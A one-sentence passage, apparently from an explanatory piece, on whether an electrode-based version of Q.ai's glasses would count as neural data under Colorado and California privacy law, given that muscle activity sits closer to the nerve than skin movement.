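The electrode version of Q.ai's glasses would be a harder case in Colorado and California, because muscle activity is one step closer to the nerve than skin movement is, though measuring it still doesn't record the nerve directly.
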